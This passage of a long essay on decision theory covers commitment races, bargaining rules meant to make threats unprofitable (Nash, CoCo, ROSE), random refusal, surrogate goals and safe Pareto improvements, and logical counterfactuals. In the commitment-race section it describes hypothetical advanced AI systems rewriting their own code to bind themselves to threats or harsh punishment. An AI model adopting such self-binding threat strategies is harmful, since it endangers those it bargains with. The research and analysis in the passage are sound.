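3. ZFC can prove that the agent takes both boxes in either case, and the proof is short enough for the predictor to find. She therefore leaves box B empty.

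The result changes if the predictor and the agent swap methods of proof, so that the predictor searches all proofs in PA and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a certain length. The PA agent could only reproduce the predictor's proofs, but the ZFC agent can also prove that their conclusions are true. ZFC can therefore prove that the agent takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does. This lets the agent prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the money.

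One comment on the post argues that the PA agent may be right to take both boxes, since its axioms don't imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent. Even so, it is worrying that the agent can prove that taking only box B would yield nothing, but not that it would yield a million.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a number game, devised by Slepnev, that has the same feature without the mathematical logic. A human and an agent that can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human writes 9. The agent simulates her, sees the 9, and can do no better than write 1.

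The agent would have done better with a policy of writing 5 whatever the simulation showed, provided the human could foresee this and write 5 as well. It could still run the simulation, as long as it didn't act on the result. But it would have to adopt the policy before it learned of the 9, because after that its best reply is 1.

Dai's later design, UDT2, lets an agent decide how long to think before it picks a policy. Stopping early protects the agent from acting on facts that an opponent wants it to learn, so it has a reason to commit to a policy before it understands its situation. But an agent that has thought only briefly may have poor beliefs and may not realise how poor they are.

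### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo drew attention to this incentive in 2019 and called the resulting contest a commitment race. The simplest case is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash.

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that care only about the expected consequences of their acts. Such an agent ignores how its options came about, even if somebody arranged them maliciously. It will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and not retaliate, and it will give in to any credible threat unless it has enough of a reputation to protect. Kokotajlo calls it both a bully and a coward. When two such agents meet, the one that committed first can largely control the other.

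"Earlier" here means earlier in an agent's reasoning, not earlier by the clock. Each agent gradually learns about the others as it thinks, and it gives way to any commitments it learns about before making its own. To avoid giving way, it has to commit before it thinks about what the others might do. But it would like to know more before doing anything drastic, and all the agents would be better off if everyone waited. Even so, each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

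An updateless agent in effect makes a great many commitments at once, so it still faces the race to commit first. It does well against an agent that adapts to whatever it observes, because it can bully that agent or refuse to be bullied. But two updateless agents each want to fix a policy before learning the other's, like two people trying to coordinate by writing down their decisions without looking at each other's. Choosing policies instead of actions, or rules for choosing policies, makes this worse, because each agent has more options to compare and a stronger reason to hurry.

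Two agents risk making incompatible commitments before they know about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. They have slightly different standards for what counts as a fair share, and each regards a demand for more than that share as bullying. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war. Each only wanted to be the sort of agent that refuses threats, and an agent could get into this position by trying to follow the 2010 claim.

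People seldom end up in such wars, but Kokotajlo suggests several reasons why AI systems might do so more often. A person can't make a lifelong commitment at will. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily couldn't bind herself to do it. An AI could bind itself by changing its code, and others might be able to verify the change. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, or may not expect to meet many others who would hear how they behaved.

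### Whether sane agents would race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents who, in some sense, "act like idiots" when they meet someone who appears committed. A sane agent would respond to an unfair demand in a way that leaves the other side no better off for making it, for instance by refusing at random just often enough. Committing to the demand sooner wouldn't help, because the response doesn't depend on who committed first.

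He compares this with his reasons for inventing TDT. He doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, so he looked for an alternative. He recommends the same suspicion towards any argument that one player gets nearly everything by moving first, especially if that player has less computing power.

This reply works well against a bully who wants to profit, since one who expects it will ask for no more than a fair share. It works less well against a bully who has already committed to his threat, because he will carry it out even if he gains nothing. He need not be stupid to do so. When he committed, he may have had good reason to expect that most victims would give in, and if he revised his policy on learning that this one won't, he would lose what he had gained by committing.

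Dai wasn't convinced either. He said he had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others had got stuck in roughly the same place. He didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one particular game into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He found it just as plausible that clever agents would try to win the races using every trick they could think of, perhaps with some trading along the way. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve. He said he had been describing properties that a solution should have, and didn't claim he could derive one.

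Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic, although he has made the problem one of his priorities. A bully's strategy works only if most of the agents he meets will give in. If many of them have evolved or learned to resist exploitation, bullying gets him into damaging fights and may turn everyone against him. Hardly any agent starts out caring only about consequences in Kokotajlo's narrow sense, and an agent that understands commitment races has a reason not to become one that does. He also suggests that an agent could avoid thinking about what particular adversaries might do until it has worked out good principles for bargaining. Dai is less hopeful about AI systems that learn from people, because people are bad at resisting threats, as when governments negotiate with terrorists, which they often do.

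### Agents with different priors

An updateless agent judges its policies by its prior, the probabilities it assigns before taking any observations into account. Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that being updateless isn't enough to ensure that superintelligent agents avoid conflict. In his view, every agent faces a trade-off. Letting its actions depend on what it learns about others helps it respond well to some of them but may let others exploit it, while an agent that ignores this information is harder to exploit but risks disaster. An updateless agent uses its prior to settle the trade-off, so agents with different priors can settle it in incompatible ways.

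Suppose the baron is deciding whether to bind himself to blackmail the countess regardless of how she will respond. He would gain 10 if she pays and lose 100 if she refuses, so binding himself is worthwhile if he thinks she is more than about 91% likely to pay. The countess is deciding whether to bind herself to refuse. The baron demands a tenth of what she would lose from the scandal, so refusing is better if she thinks that fewer than 10% of barons have bound themselves and that the rest check how she will respond before blackmailing her.

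Suppose the baron's prior probability that the countess will pay is 95%, and her prior probability that he has bound himself is 5%. He then expects to gain 4.5 on average by committing, while she expects to lose 5 on average by refusing and 10 by paying. He therefore commits, she commits to refusing, and each loses 100. Neither has misapplied an updateless theory, and the countess has behaved exactly as the 2010 claim predicts.

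Yudkowsky objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. He pointed out that an updateless agent can learn as much as it likes, because learning just means reacting to news in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self still faces the same trade-off, because it can rely only on its prior to decide which news to react to. He said he had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would arrive at priors, or ideas of fairness, that let them coordinate.

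Greater intelligence might not be enough to solve this. Some tasks, such as beating a human at Go, have a fixed difficulty and become easy for a sufficiently capable agent, but beating a copy of itself doesn't get easier as the agent improves. Soto thinks agreeing on a good outcome is more like playing a copy, since better reasoners will find better ways to cooperate and also better ways to get a slightly larger share.

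One suggested compromise is to be updateless about observations but to update on the results of calculations. Such an agent has no reason to avoid thinking, so it has less reason to hurry. It loses money in a version of counterfactual mugging where a mathematical fact replaces the coin, but a person might accept that loss. Soto answered that it may be impossible to separate observations from calculations cleanly. Other agents might also refuse the compromise to exploit those who adopt it. The compromise would therefore help most if nearly everyone adopted it, and agents who have never been in contact can't arrange that.

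### Revising the prior

A prior can also go wrong by omitting a possibility. A countess who has never imagined a baron willing to ruin himself assigns no probability to meeting one. *Open-minded updatelessness* considers what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility it had missed. A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan, while an open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the outset, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that would have been best by that prior. Unlike in ordinary updating, the agent doesn't raise the probability of a hypothesis merely because it fits the agent's observations.

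The post uses a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor who moves before she does. A normal predictor foresees her policy and responds in the way that is best for him, so he swerves if she will keep going whatever he does, and keeps going if she would swerve in response. A crazy predictor keeps going whatever her policy is. Alice at first knows only about the normal kind, and thinks of the crazy kind only when she sees a predictor keep going.

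Suppose that winning is worth 1 to her, backing down costs 1 and a crash costs 9. Suppose also that, once she has thought of crazy predictors, she decides that she should have given the two kinds equal odds. Her policies then compare as follows:

| | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep going whatever he does** | 1 | −9 | −4 |
| **Swerve if he keeps going** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

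With these payoffs, she should swerve if the prior probability of a crazy predictor is more than 20%. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves and avoids the crash, while a closed-minded Alice keeps going, which is fine if the predictor is normal but leads to a crash if it is crazy.

A normal predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice. He knows that if he keeps going, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve. So he keeps going, and she loses 1 when a closed-minded Alice would have gained 1. The post describes a cautious variant that revises its policy only when doing so wouldn't expose it to this kind of exploitation. But in this game it keeps going and loses 4 on average under Alice's own revised prior. The post shows that no agent can both always avoid exploitation and always follow the policy that is best under its revised prior. The post argues for the exploitable version on the grounds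 that Alice would have chosen the same policy if she had known about crazy predictors all along.

Blackmail works the same way. When the countess receives a letter, she may realize for the first time that some barons bind themselves. If she decides she should have put their share above 10%, she pays. An ordinary baron who foresees this will send the letter to give her the idea, and she will pay a blackmailer she would have deterred if she were closed-minded.

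Kokotajlo suspects that this recreates the commitment race, with agents now trying to influence what others think of. An agent that behaves outrageously can get others to add that behaviour to their priors and then give in to it. Defenders of the proposal reply that Alice is no worse off than if she had considered every possibility from the start, in which case she would also have chosen to swerve. They think the benefit is that agents are free to keep thinking, because an agent that can later correct a foolish prior has less to fear from committing early.

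The proposal still needs a way to choose the revised prior and to handle mathematical facts the agent hasn't yet worked out. It also doesn't guarantee an agent will remain open-minded. *Open-minded updatelessness* notes that other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An open-minded agent that realised this might close its mind, and it would want to do so before its rivals did.

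## Bargaining rules meant to make threats unprofitable

Two agents who commit to incompatible demands have no rule for deciding which of them should back down. If both accepted the same rule for dividing gains, they would have less to gain by racing to commit first. The part of the 2010 claim about trade needs such a rule too, because anyone who could predict that an agent accepted every beneficial trade would offer it only the least beneficial ones.

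In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky describes two agents who know each other's source code and play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Over the four rounds, each gets 8 if both always defect and 12 if both always cooperate. One agent finds that the other will cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, provided that the first agent cooperates in all four. The first agent would then get 9 and the other 14.

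This trade is beneficial, since 9 is more than 8. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that a rational agent should refuse, because otherwise everyone who knew its code would propose the same deal. So if the advice to engage in every positive trade is taken literally, he rejected it three years later.

### What the standard rules give an extorter

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash published the best-known rule for dividing gains. It picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail. If they can pay each other in money that both value equally, the rule splits the total gain equally. For example, if a seller values a lamp at $5 and a buyer values it at $13, the price is $9 and each gains $4.

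Whether the target pays in the extortion game depends on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the talks fail. If it is the default outcome, in which the target refuses and the extorter spares her, they have no gain to divide and she pays nothing. In Nash's 1953 version, the players choose this point themselves. Each first announces a threat, which he must carry out if the talks fail, and they then split what they gain by avoiding both threats. This version doesn't require anyone to identify a default, but players can profit from making threats.

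Suppose that the extorter and the target can make side payments of any size. The highest total they can reach is 0. If he threatens to harm her and she threatens to refuse, a breakdown would give him −1 and her −100, a total of −101. Agreement therefore saves 101, and each gets half of that on top of the threatened payoff:

- Extorter: −1 + 50.5 = 49.5
- Target: −100 + 50.5 = −49.5

Under this rule, the threatener's share is half the difference between his threatened payoff and his target's, so neither of them can do better with a different threat. If he carried out his threat, he would lose 1 and she would lose 100. That increases the difference by 99, so the rule awards him 49.5, although he originally demanded only 10. If he could make her lose 1,000 while still losing only 1 himself, the rule would award him 499.5.

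The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, of the game theorists Adam and Ehud Kalai gives the same answer by another route. It splits the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, the players share the highest possible total equally, which here means 0 each. In the competitive part, they fight over the difference between their payoffs, the extorter's minus the target's:

| | Extorter spares | Extorter harms |
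|---|---|---|
| **Target refuses** | 0 | 99 |
| **Target pays** | 20 | 119 |

He wants the difference to be high and she wants it to be low, so he harms her and she refuses, which makes it 99. The loser gives the winner half of that, which is again 49.5.

The LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions* describes the contest behind the CoCo value as one in which each side maximises its own utility minus its opponent's. Hurting the opponent by 1 is then worth as much to a player as gaining 1. The CoCo value is nevertheless the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions. The crucial condition is that gaining an extra option should never make a player worse off. This is stronger than it sounds, because a driver in Chicken who can swerve may do worse than one who can't. It also means that acquiring a weapon can never reduce a player's share.

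Nash's rule and the Kalais' rule each determine what two players get if both accept the rule. An extorter would happily accept either one, but a target who can commit to refusing has no reason to accept.

### Refusing at random

Yudkowsky's 2013 post proposes a principle for agents who may not agree on any rule. An agent with some idea of a fair outcome should accept less than its share of that outcome only if the other side also gets less than its share. The same applies to the equilibrium they fall back on if bargaining fails. In the extortion game, suppose the target thinks it fair that nobody pays and nobody suffers harm. Paying breaks the principle, because she loses 10 and the extorter gains 10. Refusing and suffering the harm is consistent with it, because both lose.

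The principle also allows partial deals. Suppose one agent in the four-round game considers 12 each fair, while the other sincerely believes 11 for the first agent and 13 for itself is fair. If the first agent accepted that split, it would reward others for adopting self-serving ideas of fairness. It can instead accept a deal that gives it 10 and the other agent 11. The other agent then doesn't benefit from its idea of fairness, because it gets less than the 12 it could have had from an even split. Both still do better than the 8 each would get by defecting throughout.

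A simpler version is Yudkowsky's later advice to refuse unfair demands at random. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A responder who thinks 5 out of 10 is fair, and who faces a demand for 6, accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then gets just under 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average. For any demand *d* above 5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/*d*, with these approximate results:

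| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 0 | 5 |

No further proof is needed that greedy demands are unprofitable against this policy, but the result depends on what else the proposer can do. Yudkowsky warned that a penalty won't deter a proposer who can get the same deal elsewhere after a refusal, so the responder has to take such opportunities into account.

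A self-interested responder would often adopt this policy even if nobody else did. Suppose some proposers predict her and demand whatever pays them best, while the rest always demand 6. If she accepts everything, the predictors demand 9, so she gets 1 from them and 4 from the stubborn ones. If she refuses at random, the predictors demand 5, so she gets 5 from them and 3.33 on average from the stubborn ones. She does better by refusing at random unless more than 6/7 of the proposers are stubborn.

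The same method works against threats. The baron gains 10 if the countess pays and loses 100 if she refuses and he carries out the threat. If she pays with a probability just under 10/11, he expects to lose slightly, so a baron who predicts her will leave her alone. If he has bound himself to the threat anyway, she loses about 18 on average, compared with 100 if she always refuses. The target in the extortion game benefits much less, because the extorter loses only 1 by harming her. She can pay no more than one time in eleven without making the threat profitable, and against a committed extorter she still loses about 92 on average. This policy departs from the 2010 claim that an agent should ignore blackmail, since the agent sometimes pays, though too rarely for the blackmailer to expect a profit.

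Two such agents waste part of the gains if they disagree about what is fair. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong proposed that each player should get what the *other* considers that player's fair share. If both think they deserve 6 out of 10, they get 4 each and waste 2. If both think they deserve 8, they get 2 each and waste 6. In the four-round example, Armstrong's version gives the two agents 11 and 12, which is better for both than Yudkowsky's 10 and 11.

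Another participant pointed out a weakness in Armstrong's version. An agent's own payoff doesn't depend on how much it grants the other, so a slightly spiteful agent can punish the other without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's extra penalty gives such an agent a reason not to do this, but it destroys more value when the disagreement is honest. Armstrong also noted that the agents could still blackmail each other while negotiating over whether to change their ideas of fairness.

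None of this defines what is fair. Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" definition of the fair outcome, partly because different players' utilities have no common scale on which to split them evenly. *Cooperative Oracles*, which formalises his principle, likewise takes as given each player's "fair set" of outcomes, in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor, a pseudonymous LessWrong author, proposed a definition of the fair outcome in 2022. It is called the ROSE value, for "random-order surplus extraction", and it is meant to replace the CoCo value. For two players who can pay each other and who know each other's payoffs, it works as follows:

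1. Give one player the initiative. He commits to a move, and the other player would respond with whatever suits her best.
2. He pays her just enough to choose the response with the highest total payoff instead. The move is therefore worth that total to him, minus the most she could have got for herself. He picks the move that is worth the most by this measure.
3. She offers him the same amount to play his part in the best outcome of the whole game, and keeps whatever is left.
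4. Work out the payoffs again with the initiative reversed, and average the two results.

Suppose the extorter has the initiative in the extortion game. If he spares the target, the highest total is 0 and the most she can get is 0, so sparing her is worth 0 to him. If he harms her, the highest total is −101 and the most she can get is −100, so harming her is worth −1, and he spares her. When she has the initiative, refusing is worth 0 to her and paying is worth −10, so she refuses. Both players therefore get 0, whereas the CoCo value gave the extorter 49.5. Harming her doesn't help him because it reduces the total by at least as much as it reduces what he has to leave her.

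Diffractor proved that the ROSE value doesn't change if every player acquires buttons that destroy any amount of anyone else's utility, and that it never gives a player less than she could secure on her own. In the special case where one player acts and the other can only pay him, Diffractor also proved that the ROSE value is the only rule that satisfies five conditions, including this resistance to threats. A similar argument for two-player games in general needs less natural conditions, and Diffractor wasn't satisfied with it.

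The ROSE value resists only harm that the threatener does regardless of how the victim responds, but most blackmail is conditional. Suppose the extorter can set up a machine that harms the target unless she pays him 10. When he has the initiative, the highest total payoff is 0, because she can pay to avoid the harm, and the highest payoff she can get for herself is −10. He therefore gets 0 − (−10) = 10. When she has the initiative, he still gets nothing, so the ROSE value gives him the average, 5. The CoCo value would still give him 49.5. But if she could afford to pay just under 100, he could set the machine to require that much, and the ROSE value would give him almost 50.

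Diffractor acknowledged this problem but noted that under the ROSE value, a conditional threat is rewarded in proportion to what the threatener gets out of it, not to how much it hurts. This at least removes the reason to invent more horrible weapons. In a later comment, Diffractor reported finding a different rule that provably avoids the problem but still needed a lot of work.

A rule that gave nothing to people who make conditional threats might also give nothing to sellers. One reader imagined a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only hand it over or throw it away. Under the ROSE value he gets one cent for it, since throwing it away would earn him nothing. In the lamp example, by contrast, a sale requires both sides to agree on a price. The seller would charge $13 if he had the initiative and the buyer would pay $5 if she had it, so the price is $9, halfway between. The seller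 profits because he can insist on "no money, no lamp", and the extorter profits from his machine in the same way. The ROSE value treats these two demands alike, and a rule that treated them differently would first have to distinguish threats from offers.

The theory has further gaps when players can't pay each other. A bargaining problem may then have several ROSE outcomes, so the players would have to bargain over which one to choose, and Diffractor hasn't proved that every game has a ROSE outcome. Diffractor also conceded that the ROSE value doesn't follow from an account of how rational agents behave. An extorter who expects more from some other rule has no reason to switch to it. But a target could adopt the ROSE value on her own as her idea of fairness and enforce it by refusing greedier demands at random.

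### Making failed threats less harmful

A victim who refuses at random will sometimes meet a threatener who carries out his threat. *Safe Pareto improvements*, which Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced, are meant to reduce the damage when this happens. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It is a safe one if this holds however the players would otherwise have played the game. For example, two countries about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery for it, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. They would avoid the destruction, and they wouldn't have to agree on who ought to have the land.

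Tobias Baumann had proposed an application to threats in 2017, which he called a *surrogate goal*. Suppose that the target sends a delegate to deal with the extorter, and that she makes the delegate care as much about a certain vase as about the harm the extorter could do to her. The vase is really worth only 1 to her. Smashing it would cost the extorter 0.5, while harming her would cost him 1, so he prefers to threaten the vase. If the delegate gives in to either threat 90% of the time, the average payoffs are:

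| Extorter threatens | Extorter's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **to harm the target** | 8.9 | −19 |
| **to smash the vase** | 8.95 | −9.1 |

The target does much better, although the extorter makes his threat in both cases and usually gets his money. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which tries to make language-model agents respond the same way to both kinds of threat, lists two advantages of surrogate goals over a commitment never to give in. A surrogate goal doesn't hurt the threatener, so he has no reason to resist it, and the agent doesn't need to judge which side is in the stronger position.

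A self-interested target could therefore adopt a surrogate goal without the extorter's agreement, but he has to believe that she really has it. She would be tempted to tell the delegate not to waste money on a vase, and if the extorter suspects that she has, he will go back to threatening her. The vase also mustn't be too easy to smash. Threatening the target is worthwhile for the extorter only if the chance of payment is above about 9%, but threatening the vase is worthwhile above about 5%. If the delegate pays 7% of the time, the surrogate goal leads the extorter to make a threat he would not otherwise have made.

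Players can also agree on a safe improvement together. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. Each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both have bound themselves to act in a certain way for each combination of answers. The first player's payoff comes first:

| Choices | Ordinary Chicken | With the agreement |
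|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In this version of the game, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never do this on his own, but the combined payoff is higher than in any other outcome. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays him 3, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each.

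Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Whatever they would have done, both end up at least as well off. The proof assumes that players never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Under these assumptions both players should sign the agreement, but neither can put it into effect alone.

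This method can't make the explosion in the cookie example less bad. In the two peaceful outcomes, one player has the cookie, and no arrangement between the players can give both more than that. Each player's new payoffs must lie on a straight line when plotted against the old ones. If the line leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, it also leaves −100, the payoff for the explosion, unchanged.

Outside money can get around this. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players sell an outside party a security whose value depends on what they write, and prove that a safe improvement then exists in nearly every game where the total payoff can vary. In their tests on randomly generated games, letting the players pay each other was especially effective at making safe improvements more common. Researchers have also recently looked for weaker requirements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises that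 the other side can check only afterwards, such as a promise not to use certain actions. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) covers how to infer that one game is safely better than another without predicting which equilibrium the players would reach.

### Would agents agree to renegotiate?

Even if an improvement is safe, an agent may hesitate to accept it for fear of weakening its bargaining position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when this fear is justified. In its model, players submit programs that can read each other's code, and each player chooses the program that does best given her beliefs about the other side. These beliefs may be wrong, so the programs can clash.

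In one example, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. Slot 1 gives their employers payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody meets and both employers get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own employer's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield.

A *renegotiation program* deals with such a clash by first checking that the other program will also renegotiate, then working out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry out that improvement. Otherwise they follow their original plans.

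DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player expects to do at least as well if she turns her program into one that renegotiates. They assume she is certain that the other side won't punish her for the change, meaning its program will respond to hers exactly as it would have responded to the original unless the two actually renegotiate. A self-interested player can then make the change alone without expecting to do worse, but she gains only if the other side has made it too.

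The players must still agree on which improvement to make, and that could restart the dispute. The programs can reduce this problem by each announcing a *set* of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse.

Suppose the assistants would otherwise end up with nothing. The first can safely add any outcome that gives the second employer 1, because 1 is the least she gets in any efficient outcome. Adding such outcomes doesn't give the second assistant a reason to hold out for more. If both reason this way, they meet in slot 3 at worst. More generally, under similar assumptions about punishment, each player can expect at least the lowest payoff she gets in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that this guarantee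 can't be raised, since players may hold beliefs that prevent them from agreeing on anything better.

With this guarantee, two programs that would otherwise have caused the explosion in the cookie example could destroy the cookie instead, since both players get at least 0 in every efficient outcome. In the extortion game, if the extorter has bound himself to harm the target and she has bound herself to refuse, renegotiation would improve their payoffs from −1 and −100 to at least 0 and −10, the lowest each can get in an efficient outcome. In the worst case she loses as much as if she had paid, but he doesn't get the money.

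Renegotiation would also spare the extorter the loss of 1 that he used to take by carrying out a failed threat. An extorter who held back because of that loss might now bind himself to the threat, and the target would have been safer refusing to renegotiate. The proofs exclude this by assuming that she is certain it won't happen. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would treat a renegotiating program worse when that program treats them no differently, but they leave open which realistic conditions would violate their assumptions, and extortion seems a likely candidate.

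## Why the decision rule itself lacks a full definition

A player in these games can choose between two programs just by comparing what each would do once she had submitted it. An agent who follows TDT, UDT or FDT instead has to ask what would happen if the computation she is running gave a different output. But a computation with fixed code and a fixed input has only one output. If hers returns "refuse", supposing that it returns "pay" is like supposing that 678 × 987 is 669,168, when it is actually 669,186. Decision theorists call a statement about what would follow from such a supposition a logical counterfactual, and they have no agreed account of which ones are true.

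Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions, as Schwarz points out. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. But by the rules of such proofs, everything follows from a false mathematical statement. If FDT used those rules, an agent who in fact takes one box could conclude that if FDT recommended taking both, box B would be empty, but also that it would hold a million dollars, or a round square. FDT needs a rule that allows the first conclusion and blocks the others, and Schwarz knows of no good model for such a rule.

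He also doubts that the agent's beliefs would remain coherent. When she supposes that her computation returns "pay", she presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that it returns "refuse". Her probabilities then violate the laws of probability.

It is also unclear what she should hold fixed when she supposes that her function gives a different answer. Suppose its actual answers are to refuse blackmail and accept fair trades. If she supposes that its answer to blackmail is to pay, she needs to know whether its answer to the trades stays the same. If it doesn't, she might choose her answer to the blackmailer because of what it would imply about trading. Choosing a whole policy removes some of this difficulty, because she then sets her answer to every situation explicitly. But she still needs a way to treat other people's functions that merely resemble hers.

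Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares don't replace the logical counterfactual with an ordinary supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who refuses". Such agents are possible, so the supposition is not impossible. But the agent would still have to know what else would be different if she were that kind of agent, including her twin and the predictor's model of her, and this is most of what a logical counterfactual was meant to provide.

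### The five-and-ten problem

Proof-based UDT is one way to make the question precise. In it, the world is a program that calls the agent's program, and the agent searches for proofs of the form "if I do this, I get that", using PA, the same axioms that FairBot uses.

A simple version of the rule goes wrong when the agent has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose the agent works through a list of pairs of payoffs. For each pair (*x*, *y*), it checks whether Peano arithmetic proves "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". At the first pair that passes, it stops and takes the bill with the higher number. Suppose also that the list begins with (5, 0).

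1. If PA proves the statement for (5, 0), the agent stops there and takes the $5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of the statement is true. It doesn't take the 10, so "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true.
3. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, and PA can establish this from the agent's code. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the statement.
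4. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

The agent leaves the $10 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. This statement is true, but only because the agent leaves the $10.

The same design can pay a blackmailer it would have deterred by refusing. Suppose the blackmailer writes only to agents who will pay, and the first pair on the agent's list is a loss of $1,000 for paying and a loss of $1,000,000 for refusing. If PA proves this pair, the agent pays, so the blackmailer writes and the agent loses $1,000. The first half of the pair is then true, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent doesn't refuse. PA can therefore prove that the pair is true if PA proves it. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the pair, and the agent pays.

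Soares and Fallenstein describe a better algorithm, which goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a policy that PA proves would lead to each one. It returns the first such policy it finds. With the two bills, it first looks for a way to get $10, finds that taking the $10 bill does this, and takes it. Vacuous proofs now make a rejected option look good instead of bad. If PA proved that the algorithm would not return some policy, PA would also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, and the algorithm would return it. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that the algorithm would reject a policy.

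One test of this algorithm is a version of blackmail that CDT agents do not escape by rewriting themselves. The researcher with the computer virus already has the trading agent's original source code, but the agent can still modify itself before she decides whether to release the virus. A CDT agent doesn't make itself a refuser, because it regards her copy as causally separate from itself. It would even spend up to $49 million to avoid the modification, since a refuser would lose $150 million to the virus and a payer would lose only $100 million. An agent with a bad decision rule therefore can't be relied on to replace it with a good one.

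The proof-based algorithm considers outcomes of 0, −100 and −150, in millions of dollars. It finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because the researcher blackmails agents that pay. It finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the copy she examines would refuse too and she would never release the virus. So it refuses. This result is rigorous, but it covers only one blackmailer, whose code the agent knows and who acts only after predicting payment perfectly. If her code released the virus regardless, the algorithm would find no way to get 0, and it would pay because it would next find a proof that paying leads to −100.

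Soares and Fallenstein offer the algorithm as a definition of a good choice, since no computer can always determine whether a proof exists. Even as a definition, it can't handle outcomes that depend on chance, and Peano Arithmetic may lack the proofs the algorithm needs if other agents are searching for proofs about what it will do.

The algorithm can also misjudge what other programs should do. Suppose a program always returns "low", and that returning "high", "medium" or "low" would be worth 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Peano Arithmetic proves that the program never returns "medium", so it also proves that returning "medium" would yield 3. The algorithm may therefore identify "medium" as the program's best policy. One could object that a program that can only return "low" isn't choosing anything. Soares and Fallenstein ask where to draw the line, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts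 as an agent. They conclude that logical implication may be the wrong way to formalise "what would happen if".

### Acting against any proof

The usual fix for the five-and-ten problem is the chicken rule. Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some particular action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately.

Under the chicken rule, if PA proved that the agent would leave the $10, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it can't prove which bill the agent will leave, and "if I take the 10, I get 0" can't be proved by first proving that the agent won't take the $10. The argument from Löb's theorem also fails at its first step. To show that the agent takes the $5, PA would have to show that the chicken rule doesn't make it do something else first. That requires proving that PA contains no proof of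 a certain kind, which amounts to proving its own consistency.

Under the rule, an agent whose axioms turned out to be inconsistent would find a proof that it wouldn't do something terrible, and would then do it. The rule can matter even if inconsistency is unlikely, because another party can base its own actions on whether the agent acted because of the rule.

### Acts with probability zero

An agent in an uncertain world needs expected values, and proofs don't supply those. The natural move is to assign probabilities to what its own computation will return and then condition on each possible output, much as an EDT agent conditions on her act. The probability of an outcome *o* given an act *a* is

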